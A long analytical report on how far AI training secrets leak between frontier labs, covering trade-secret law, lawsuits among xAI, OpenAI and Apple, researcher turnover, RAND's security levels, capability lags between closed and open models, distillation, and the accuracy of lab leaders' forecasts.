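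Most of this held up. On 7 April, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) described "a fundamentally new model class". Anthropic wrote of "Mythos-class models" and published scores well above those of Opus 4.6. The name Capybara did not appear in the announcement. Nor did the model's size, so "larger" remained unconfirmed, although the price of $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output was at least compatible with a model that is expensive to run. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.)

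Rivals could also learn from the official announcement what kind of test to give their own next models. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

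Neither the drafts nor the announcement explained how Anthropic had achieved the model's gains. In its system card, the company credited the gains it could identify to human research and withheld the details as too sensitive. The exposed information was accurate as far as we can tell, but it could have misled a rival who read only that the model was larger into thinking that size explained all the gains.

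### Reading products and papers

Once a model is on sale, competitors no longer need rumours about what it can do. They can test it the same day and compare its speed and price with their own costs. This gives them the result almost perfectly. Levin and colleagues' respondents found that taking a product apart revealed more about products than about the processes that made them, and the same is probably true of AI models. A rival can see that a model checks its own work, for instance, without learning how the lab trained it to. (Distillation can transfer some of the ability without the explanation.)

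Different training methods can produce similar behaviour, so an engineer who guesses a rival's training method from its product will often guess wrong. This may not matter commercially. If her guess leads her to another method that works as well, her company has caught up, even if nothing leaked except that the result was possible.

Papers are better for recipes, because researchers write them for other researchers to understand and sometimes include code. But papers come out late, and labs choose what to include. DeepMind reportedly embargoes some papers for six months, longer than the few months McGrew says rivals took to take up reasoning after OpenAI showed that it worked. By the time such a paper came out, a competitor would probably have built its own version and would read the paper mainly to see how the two differed.

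## Why do labs that compete for staff struggle to keep secrets?

A lab controls what it publishes but has much less control over where its researchers work next. Most of the leading American labs are in California, where employers can't enforce noncompete agreements, so a researcher can move straight to a rival. Her old employer can object only to what she takes with her, and it has to show that somebody misused it.

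### What the law protects

Under a non-compete agreement, an employee promises not to work for a competitor for a set time after leaving. California has treated almost all such promises as void since 1872, so a lab there has to rely on trade-secret law. The information must first qualify as a trade secret, which it doesn't if rivals could readily find it out for themselves. A frontier model's weights and the methods behind them easily qualify, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*.

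A researcher's general skill isn't a trade secret, even if she acquired it at the lab's expense. In practice, skill is hard to separate from secrets, and no court order can remove her knowledge of how to spot a failing training run.

The lab must then show that someone acquired, disclosed or used the secret improperly. Courts in many places let an employer argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to her old one that she will inevitably use what she knows. California's courts reject this "inevitable disclosure" argument because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. The state's courts also hold that merely possessing a secret isn't misuse. To sue the rival as well as the employee, the lab has to show what the rival itself did.

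A researcher can legally take her skill to a rival, but not a secret recipe, whether she copied or memorised it. The fact that a method works may also be a trade secret, but if she mentions it in conversation, no log will record it. The law works best against people who copy files, which a good researcher often doesn't need to do.

### London's rule, and the case for California's

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where courts will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind had bound some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year and paid them during that time. If Buck's estimate of 2.5 months is right, most of what a leaver knew about upcoming models would be out of date by the end of a year-long non-compete. A training method that DeepMind kept secret for longer would still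 be valuable.

The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's rule against non-competes had helped Silicon Valley overtake the older technology cluster along Route 128, near Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so engineers there tended to stay with their employers. Californian engineers changed employers or founded companies, and took what they had learned with them. Each company would have preferred to bind its own staff, but the region gained more from the spread of knowledge than individual companies lost. This is close to von Hippel's account of the steelmakers, except that in California the law prevents any company from opting out.

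In the main reply, *The Case for Noncompetes* (2020), Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman argued that the difference in law couldn't explain why the two regions diverged. They also pointed out that a company may invest more in its employees' knowledge if those employees can't take it straight to a competitor.

AI labs have invested enormous sums in California without non-competes, which counts against the second point. But they have stopped publishing much of their research. A company that can't keep its staff has more reason to limit what it tells both outsiders and its own employees. Knowledge could then spread quickly among a few rich labs while the public learned less than before.

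### Eight departures from xAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, nearly all of them for OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September, accusing it of orchestrating the departures to get confidential information.

According to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026), xAI alleged that one engineer had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. It accused another of copying files to a personal device, including a recording of a meeting where Elon Musk discussed the company's plans. Both had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter. xAI had less against the others. Two admitted keeping work chats on their personal devices, one had tried and failed to open an xAI document after starting at OpenAI, and xAI didn't claim that two more had taken anything.

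OpenAI replied that it had never received or used any of this material. Its lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), argued that xAI was relying on the inevitable-disclosure doctrine, which California doesn't recognise. Beck Reed Riden reports that OpenAI also produced its recruiter's emails to show that a link xAI had found suspicious led to a description of employee benefits.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI on 24 February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote. She accepted that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees. But if a new employer were liable for what recruits did before they arrived, with no sign that it used the information, companies would risk a lawsuit whenever they hired someone who had improperly kept files.

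Lin gave xAI three weeks to revise its complaint. She refused its request for six months to investigate because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The revised complaint focused on a presentation that the engineer Xuechen Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and that it wanted to know how xAI had built its Grok 4 model. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time for good. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her view that companies routinely ask candidates to discuss their work, and that if this counted as encouraging theft, employers could be liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

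Lin decided that xAI's allegations, even if true, would not amount to wrongdoing by OpenAI. She did not decide whether any secrets had reached OpenAI, and the case ended before xAI could search OpenAI's records, so it is poor evidence about how much leaks between labs. But it shows that the law allows a lab to invite a rival's engineer to present his work and judge him on it, provided the lab doesn't push him to reveal anything confidential. The candidate, who badly wants to impress, has to decide what to leave out.

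### The separate case against Xuechen Li

xAI had already sued Li on 28 August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating a California law on computer access, and fraud. xAI alleged that he had admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he stole secrets and tried to cover his tracks, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Li has denied wrongdoing.

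Five days later Lin granted a temporary restraining order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its information. This was stricter than many non-competes. California law doesn't let a lab bar all departing staff from joining rivals, but a lab with evidence that someone took files can keep that person out for a while.

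Beck Reed Riden points out that the order also weakened xAI's case against OpenAI. OpenAI withdrew its job offer and Li never started, so xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used his knowledge.

Li may also face criminal charges. According to his court filings, he is the subject of a federal investigation, and FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. Prosecutors could use his answers in the civil case against him, and each count of trade secret theft carries up to ten years in prison. Lin ruled that he could refuse to incriminate himself, but that he had to claim that right separately for each question. xAI was still suing him in June 2026. The restraining order reflected a judge's early view of the evidence, and there is no verdict yet on whether he stole anything.

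### Proving that a model contains a stolen idea

If its case had gone further, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used xAI's secrets. In an ordinary case, outsiders can often see signs of this. For example, a salesman leaves with a customer list and his new employer starts calling the customers, or a rival's program has the same odd bugs as the original. Such signs are much harder to see in a language model, where a stolen data-cleaning trick might show up only as a slightly better score.

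Beck Reed Riden describes a self-driving car case, *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), as a possible guide. WeRide accused its former chief executive and another former manager of copying its code for a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving that WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front of the roof, as WeRide did and most competitors didn't. The court found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction, even without a direct comparison of the two companies' code.

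Suspicious speed is weaker evidence of theft in AI. Once rivals knew that OpenAI's approach to reasoning worked, they adopted it within a few months without needing stolen files. AI systems can now do some research quickly too, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows. An expert who testified that a lab couldn't have found a method independently in ten weeks would have to account for what thousands of AI agents could do working day and night.

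Beck Reed Riden adds that even the people who build these models don't understand how they work, which would make it harder still to trace a stolen file's influence. This is only partly convincing. It may be impossible to tell how much a particular trick improved a model, but a court with access to the lab's code, messages and experiment records could probably tell whether the lab tried it. Plaintiffs, however, can't demand those records without evidence of use, which they usually need the records to get.

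### Apple and OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging a "pattern of theft" in which former employees emailed themselves internal information before leaving. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that in August Apple said at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, so those 11 would be less than 3% of them.

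In November OpenAI countersued Apple. It claims that a former employee moved dozens of documents to his own devices, joined Apple, and presented OpenAI's plans to senior staff there, apparently at Apple's request (Hines, 2026, *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*). Apple denies this and calls the countersuit a distraction.

Both sides' claims are so far only allegations. They also concern hardware, including OpenAI's unreleased devices, so they provide little evidence about whether training methods leak between labs. A drawing of an unreleased product is easier to recognise at a rival company than an idea about reinforcement learning.

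One of Apple's allegations bears on hiring between labs. Apple claims that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Asking about a secret project by name goes beyond asking a candidate to describe past work. If Apple can prove its claim, it would have the kind of evidence of OpenAI's own conduct that xAI lacked.

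### How often researchers move

A lab can quickly lose the people who know the most about its work. In January 2026, two co-founders of Thinking Machines, the start-up that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, went back to OpenAI. Wired reported a single anonymous source's claim that one of them had shared confidential information with competitors, but it couldn't verify the claim. OpenAI told its staff that it didn't share the start-up's concerns.

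By August, when Lilian Weng left, four co-founders had gone within a year. Weng said being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health. Days later, The Information reported she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. Axios also lists two prominent researchers who left Google that summer, Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper for Anthropic. Meta had spent heavily on recruits for its superintelligence group, but several soon left, some for OpenAI.

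Retention figures are a better guide to ordinary turnover than famous departures. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If recruits left at a steady rate, Anthropic lost about 11% of them a year and OpenAI about 18%, though not all went to competitors. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction, so any knowledge they carried went mostly to Anthropic.

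Keeping staff is expensive. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an obvious reason to make a competitor's offers sound excessive, but nobody doubts that the sums are very large. High pay can also attract the wrong people. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei worries about recruits who join Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. The people the labs most want also care about computing power, influence over what gets built, and freedom to follow their own technical ideas.

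### Why methods are harder to guard than models

A lab can keep a model's weights on a few secure servers and forbid anyone to copy them to a laptop, but it can't confine an algorithmic insight this way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, explains that the same insight may exist in code, documents, messages, slides and several people's heads. A thief who can't get at the code may be able to photograph a screen or talk to someone who knows the insight.

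How hard an insight is to protect depends partly on its size, how many staff need it for their work, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is difficult to carry away, but anyone can memorise a trick that takes three sentences to explain. The most valuable insights aren't always large. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. That supports Aschenbrenner's claim that such leaks are possible, but not his claim about how common they were.

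Someone who steals a model's weights can run that model immediately, but has only that model. A lab that learns a better training method, by contrast, can use it in every model it builds afterwards, if it has the computing power and staff. Rival frontier labs have both, so they can get more from a leaked method than almost anyone else.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain insights, six of which are not in RAND's earlier study of weights. One of the six is using what former employees know. Experts judged that even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit this and several other weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because success depends more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The experts worried most about people who give information away without meaning to.

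RAND considers the problem tractable because, if many leaks come from carelessness, ordinary precautions should stop a good share of them. It sets out five levels of protection, each adding to the one below.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Automatic detection of intruders | Minimal |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers | Minimal |
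| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Formal compartments; monitoring of staff behaviour; no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Rules on travel and on reporting relationships; no AI coding assistants that run outside the lab | Likely to change how the organisation operates |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | Nobody works in more than one top compartment; no remote work; living quarters on site | Severe |

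A lab that worries mainly about competitors probably needs RAND's security level 2 or 3, since a rival like OpenAI is unlikely to run a billion-dollar spying operation to get Anthropic's training methods. RAND thinks many labs may already have the first two levels and could start on the third now. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to protect against governments.

RAND based the levels on expert judgment and has no count of how many secrets labs lose at each one. Only one of the 20 participants in its study was an expert in AI research, while most worked in security. They were better placed to judge how information gets out than how much a restriction would slow down a research team. "Tractable" also means only that a lab can reduce the risk, since no exit procedure can remove an idea from a departing employee's memory.

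### What the defences cost

Compartmentalisation is RAND's main recommendation because it limits what any one leaver knows. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 5% chance of leaving for a rival in a given year. If 30 people know it, the chance that at least one of them leaves for a rival that year is 79%. If five people know it, the chance is 23%. (The 5% is invented, and a leaver may keep quiet.)

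Keeping teams' work separate slows research. Two teams may repeat the same failed experiment because neither knows what the other has tried, or a specialist in training data may never hear about a problem she could have solved. RAND accepts that researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, and the OpenAI managers French-Owen considered best did this. The loss is hard to measure because nobody records the ideas two people would have had if they had talked. A lab's AI tools can also undo the separation. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal one team's work to another, but restricting what it can read makes it much less useful.

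Monitoring works best against people who copy files. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, advises companies to watch valuable employees more closely when they are selling shares, interviewing elsewhere or hinting that they may resign. That approach would have flagged Li, who xAI says quit three days after selling about $7 million of stock. But many loyal employees also sell shares when a company's stock has risen sharply, so most of the people under suspicion will be innocent. Researchers with offers from several labs may prefer one that doesn't treat them as suspects.

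Counihan and colleagues also recommend that companies ask recruits to certify that they have brought nothing with them. Such checks take little effort and help in court. But a lab is harmed by its own lax rules only when people leave. When it hires, strict rules may stop it from learning something useful, so it has more reason to search a departing employee's laptop than to ask where a new hire's ideas came from.

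Paid leave before a new job lets a researcher's knowledge go out of date, but her old lab has to pay her salary and no lab gets her work for a year. It also hurts recruitment, because someone choosing between DeepMind in London and a lab in San Francisco may not want to risk having to take a year off later. Californian labs could offer to pay departing staff to wait before joining a rival, but they probably couldn't enforce the agreement.

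Those labs rely more on shares that vest, meaning that employees receive them in stages and lose the remainder if they leave. This delays some departures, but a rival can compensate recruits for the shares they give up. Long waits for shares also put off new recruits, who don't want to be left with nothing if the job goes badly. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its rule that new staff must stay six months before any of their shares vested. The change was meant to help OpenAI hire more people, but it also gave new staff less reason to stay.

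## Do rivals catch up quickly because secrets leak?

Nobody can count the ideas that leave a lab through its employees, but outsiders can measure how long competitors take to match a new model. If secrets leak freely, this lag should be short. Several other things should also shorten it, including some unrelated to secrecy.

### How far behind are open and Chinese models?

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the leaders by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it put the average at four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index (the ECI), which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

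To get the 2026 figure, Epoch took the best open model on each day and looked for the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. The test is generous to open models, because Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as level if it won in as few as 5% of them. Requiring the open model to score higher outright raises the average lag from four months to six.

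Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. This seems inconsistent with the three-month lag for open models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. Part of the difference probably comes from the test, since a Chinese model had to score within one point of an American one to count as level. Also, some of the best early open models, such as Meta's Llama series, were American.

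The comparison on 17 benchmarks mentioned earlier measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. By this measure, open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap was smallest around January 2025 and has widened since.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found the opposite trend. They divided the history of language models into three eras, chose different benchmarks for each, and measured how long open models took to match the first leading model of the era. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1, which opened the reasoning era, and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which opened the current one. But they took six months to match GPT-5.2, which came out soon after Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests, so the improvement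 depends partly on which model they are compared with.

How far behind a model appears can depend heavily on the benchmark. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about a month and a half behind on one popular index, which gives a lot of weight to coding and agentic tasks, but about five months behind on the ECI.

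The newest figure is also one of the lowest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. A figure from release day is therefore lower than an average over time, such as Epoch's.

Lags in cybersecurity tend to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). Earlier that year, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The institute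 had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025.

### Lags between the closed labs

Open developers learn the least from gossip and hiring, so their lag is a poor measure of leaks between frontier labs. Epoch's May 2026 dataset also lists scores and release dates for closed models, which are enough to calculate how long one closed lab took to match another. The table counts a model as matched when a competitor's model has an equal or higher ECI score.

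| Model to match | Released | First rival closed lab | Days | First open-weight model | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | xAI, with Grok 4 | 84 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Google, with Gemini 3 Pro | 103 | Kimi K2.6 | 256 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | OpenAI, with GPT-5.2 | 23 | None by 28 May 2026 | Over 190 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Anthropic, with Opus 4.6 | 56 | None by 28 May 2026 | Over 160 |
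| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Google, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | None by 28 May 2026 | Over 110 |

These are the fastest rivals, and others took longer. Anthropic passed GPT-5 only after 182 days, although it came within about a tenth of a point after 109. Each score is uncertain by several points, so many of these "matches" are really ties. The lag also depends on the starting date. xAI's 84 days become 201 if counted from December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3.

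Even so, a closed rival matched o3 and GPT-5 in about three months, while open developers took more than eight. A commenter on Buck's post had the impression that much more information flows between the labs than from the labs to open developers, which could explain the gap. The closed labs' far greater computing power could explain it equally well.

The shortest lags are the most informative. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as an example of how long a training run might take. Google can't have seen GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February, worked out how OpenAI made it, and trained a match by 19 February, so it must already have been working on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google might have learned something useful about OpenAI's plans months earlier, but the dates can be explained without that.

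### Adding what the labs have inside

Published lags are counted from a model's release, so they understate how far others are behind what a lab is using privately. For example, Raschka found that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, had a score that Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. But Anthropic's staff had started using an early version of Mythos Preview 105 days before Fable 5 came out. If that version was already as capable as Fable 5, they had the capability 280 days, rather than 175, before anyone could download a model that matched it. This is plausible because scaling01 gives the announced Mythos Preview a score of 161 on the ECI and Fable 5 a score of 160.

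That is the distance between Anthropic's staff and users of open models. Amazon's own staff had Ergo before the public did, so the distance between the two companies is smaller:

gap between labs = published lag + leader's wait before release − follower's wait before release

If Amazon used Ergo internally for 30 days, which is a guess, the gap was 175 + 105 − 30 = 250 days.

Very short lags between closed labs' releases can't show who followed whom, because correcting for internal use before release can reverse the order. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. Suppose Google had used its model internally for two weeks before release and OpenAI had used its own for six. The corrected gap would be 23 + 14 − 42 = −5 days, meaning that OpenAI had its model five days before Google did.

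### Six explanations

Leaks are one of at least six reasons why a rival might catch up quickly. Each makes a somewhat different prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Rivals start before the public sees the result, and labs that share staff and friends match each other first | Closed labs do match each other first, but they also have the most computing power |
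| Independent discovery | Near-simultaneous releases, with the lead changing hands | Good fit for closed labs since late 2025 |
| Published research | Followers fall further behind as labs publish less | Unclear, because the measurements disagree about the trend |
| Distillation | Followers do best at skills they can observe in a model on sale, and worse at those a lab withholds | Some support from the longer cyber lags |
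| Tuning to benchmarks | Followers look better on public tests than on private ones | Good fit for open models |
| More computing power | Followers catch up when they buy more chips | Possible for closed labs, poor fit for Chinese ones |

Computing power is the easiest to rule out as the main reason Chinese developers are only slightly behind. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI. The two Chinese companies must be getting more capability from each chip or copying something that saves them work.

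A follower can copy a good deal without a leak. Epoch's example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. But a follower still has to find out which details matter. Z.ai and MiniMax spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would probably not do if they had someone else's complete recipe. Ideas also flow from open developers to the big labs, which can read everything those developers publish.

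Computing power only partly explains how quickly rivals catch up. The most promising explanation for the rest is distillation, which can pass on some of a stronger model's ability without revealing the methods behind it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold, though not by the full factor of ten.

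Distillation copies some abilities much better than others. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 97% on a set of mathematics problems and 72% on graduate-level science questions. A far smaller model trained on R1's outputs scored 84% on the mathematics but only 34% on the science, so the mathematics scores alone would make it seem closer to R1 than it was. Epoch adds that distillation is unlikely to fully explain reasoning ability, because a model also has to learn by trial and error on its own attempts.

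Mythos Preview is close to a natural experiment. Anthropic kept the model's cyber skills off general sale, so competitors had no ordinary way to collect its cyber outputs. If distillation were the only way to catch up, Chinese models should have stayed well behind in hacking. Yet Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say it is strong at building complete cyberattacks by itself, which Mythos Preview could also do. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry also ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open model for cyber skills.

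Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This is evidence that Z.ai worked independently, helped by the public knowledge that a model could do such things. The evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also made a large jump in cyber ability in April, by AISI's tests, and it was on sale. Z.ai could in principle have learned from its outputs, and could have distilled general coding skill from any of several models.

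The evidence is more direct for tuning to benchmarks. A developer can build training tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises its model's score on that test more than it improves the model at anything else. Epoch AI gives this as a plausible reason why open models do worse on private tests. The extra four months by which open models lag on private tests are a rough measure of how much tuning inflates their public scores, although some of the private tests are not fully private and the public and private tests cover different skills.

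Leaks and independent discovery are much harder to separate, because in both cases rivals would be working on the same thing before any of them announced it. Release dates can't show whether a lab heard about an idea from a rival or thought of it independently at the same time, so individual cases are more useful than averages.

### The Chinchilla scaling laws

The computing power needed to train a language model grows roughly with the number of its parameters multiplied by the amount of text it is trained on. A lab with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between training a large model on a little text and a smaller one on a lot. In 2022 DeepMind published its finding that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, so a lab with four times the computing power should double both. DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate that developers had been making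 their models too large and training them on too little text.

Buck heard this second-hand and doesn't say when or how people at Anthropic and OpenAI learned it. It may have leaked, or they may have discovered it independently. A lab can find the rule by training small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and comparing the results, and any lab about to spend millions on one training run has good reason to do so.

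Publication probably helped open developers with little computing power most, because those experiments were harder for them to run. The secret also lost much of its practical value within a few years. Recent models use 20 times more text per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Smaller models are cheaper to serve to customers, so developers now have a reason to train them on much more text than the rule recommends.

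### Reinforcement learning on chains of thought

OpenAI's advance was to use reinforcement learning on a model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out before answering. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that ended correctly. It learns habits such as trying a second approach when the first fails. The idea can be explained in a minute, so it should have leaked easily.

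By Buck's account, the idea behind o1 didn't leak, although OpenAI assumed that its rivals knew it. Rivals did have clues. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding a model for each correct step and hired a prominent researcher in the area, and the press had written about Q*. By mid-2024, Cloutier and colleagues write, every major lab was publishing research on giving models more computing power when they answer. Rivals were close to the idea, but none had a comparable model on sale when OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024.

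Rivals followed quickly once o1-preview was out. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, and Raschka's index rates it level with the earlier model. Cloutier and colleagues used harder tests and found that DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February, 165 days after o1-preview. By the end of March, xAI and Google also had strong reasoning models. Some of these rivals used several times less computing power than OpenAI, according to Epoch AI.

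The leak explanation doesn't fit the order of these releases well. If knowledge had spread mainly through hiring and friendships in San Francisco, Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, should have been ahead of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic was concentrating on coding at the time and may not have been in a hurry. But DeepSeek, at least, doesn't seem to have needed a former OpenAI employee. It had already developed its own reinforcement learning methods, and it learned from OpenAI's release that the approach was worth a serious effort.

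This case suggests that OpenAI kept the method from its rivals for most of a year, then lost the advantage within months of showing that it worked. A leak before September 2024 would have given at least one rival a head start, and there is little sign that any rival had one. The dates can't rule out leaks after the release, when somebody may well have told a competitor which problems to train on.

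### If labs keep secrets, why are open models so close?

The same commenter on Buck's post was puzzled that open models stayed close behind even though labs seemed to have kept many secrets from open developers. Open models are further behind than they look, which partly explains this. They are eight to ten months behind on private tests, and adding a six-week release delay, as for Mythos Preview, brings the gap to about nine and a half to eleven and a half months.

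A gap that long is consistent with labs keeping many secrets. Suppose every important method stays inside the closed labs for nine months, then gets out through a paper, a leak, a departing employee or independent rediscovery. Open developers would always be missing the latest nine months of work, which could include dozens of methods, but their models would never fall much more than a year behind. So both of the commenter's impressions can be right, as long as most methods don't stay secret for long.

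If secrets lasted for several years, open developers would miss more of them each year and fall further behind, so a steady lag would be harder to explain. Distillation could hide this for a while, because a developer that trains on a rival's outputs can keep up in capability even as its knowledge of how to build such a model from scratch grows more outdated. That developer would then struggle if the leading labs stopped selling their best models.

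The 17-benchmark comparison shows a growing gap since early 2025, but Cloutier and colleagues' figures suggest the opposite, and a chip shortage could widen the gap even if labs kept no secrets. Tang Jie of Z.ai, who knows the Chinese side better than most, said in early 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, six months before his company released GLM-5.3.

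## How accurate have insiders' forecasts and leaked reports been?

If working at a frontier lab helps people see where AI is heading, they should predict it better than outsiders do. Lab leaders have made several predictions whose dates have now passed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected many of them to compare with experts' forecasts. The outcomes below are as of early December 2026.

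| Who and when | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" that AI will surpass "any single human by the end of 2025" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), January 2025 | DeepMind and outside mathematicians are "close to solving" a Millennium Prize problem, within "a year or year and a half" | July 2026 | Missed, but OpenAI solved the same problem in September 2026 |
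| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed, probably by several months |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), October 2025 | "Plausible" that OpenAI will have "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
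| Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Altman, October 2025 | "A legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Open |
| Altman, January 2025 | "AGI will probably get developed" during Donald Trump's second term | January 2029 | Open |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | May 2030 | Open |

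(AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds.)

These claims aren't a fair sample, because people remember the bold ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that logs "the loudest" predictions, had marked four of its five settled forecasts as misses by September. One of the misses was Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, though that grade is debatable because some programmers were already using them. The one hit was a forecast of a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Such lists also leave out correct predictions made in private, such as when an engineer tells friends what the next model will do.

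### Who writes Anthropic's code?

Amodei made his forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025. He was fairly definite that AI would be writing 90% of code, but said only that it "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months. Fortune (2025) left the "may" out of its photo caption. Amodei also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

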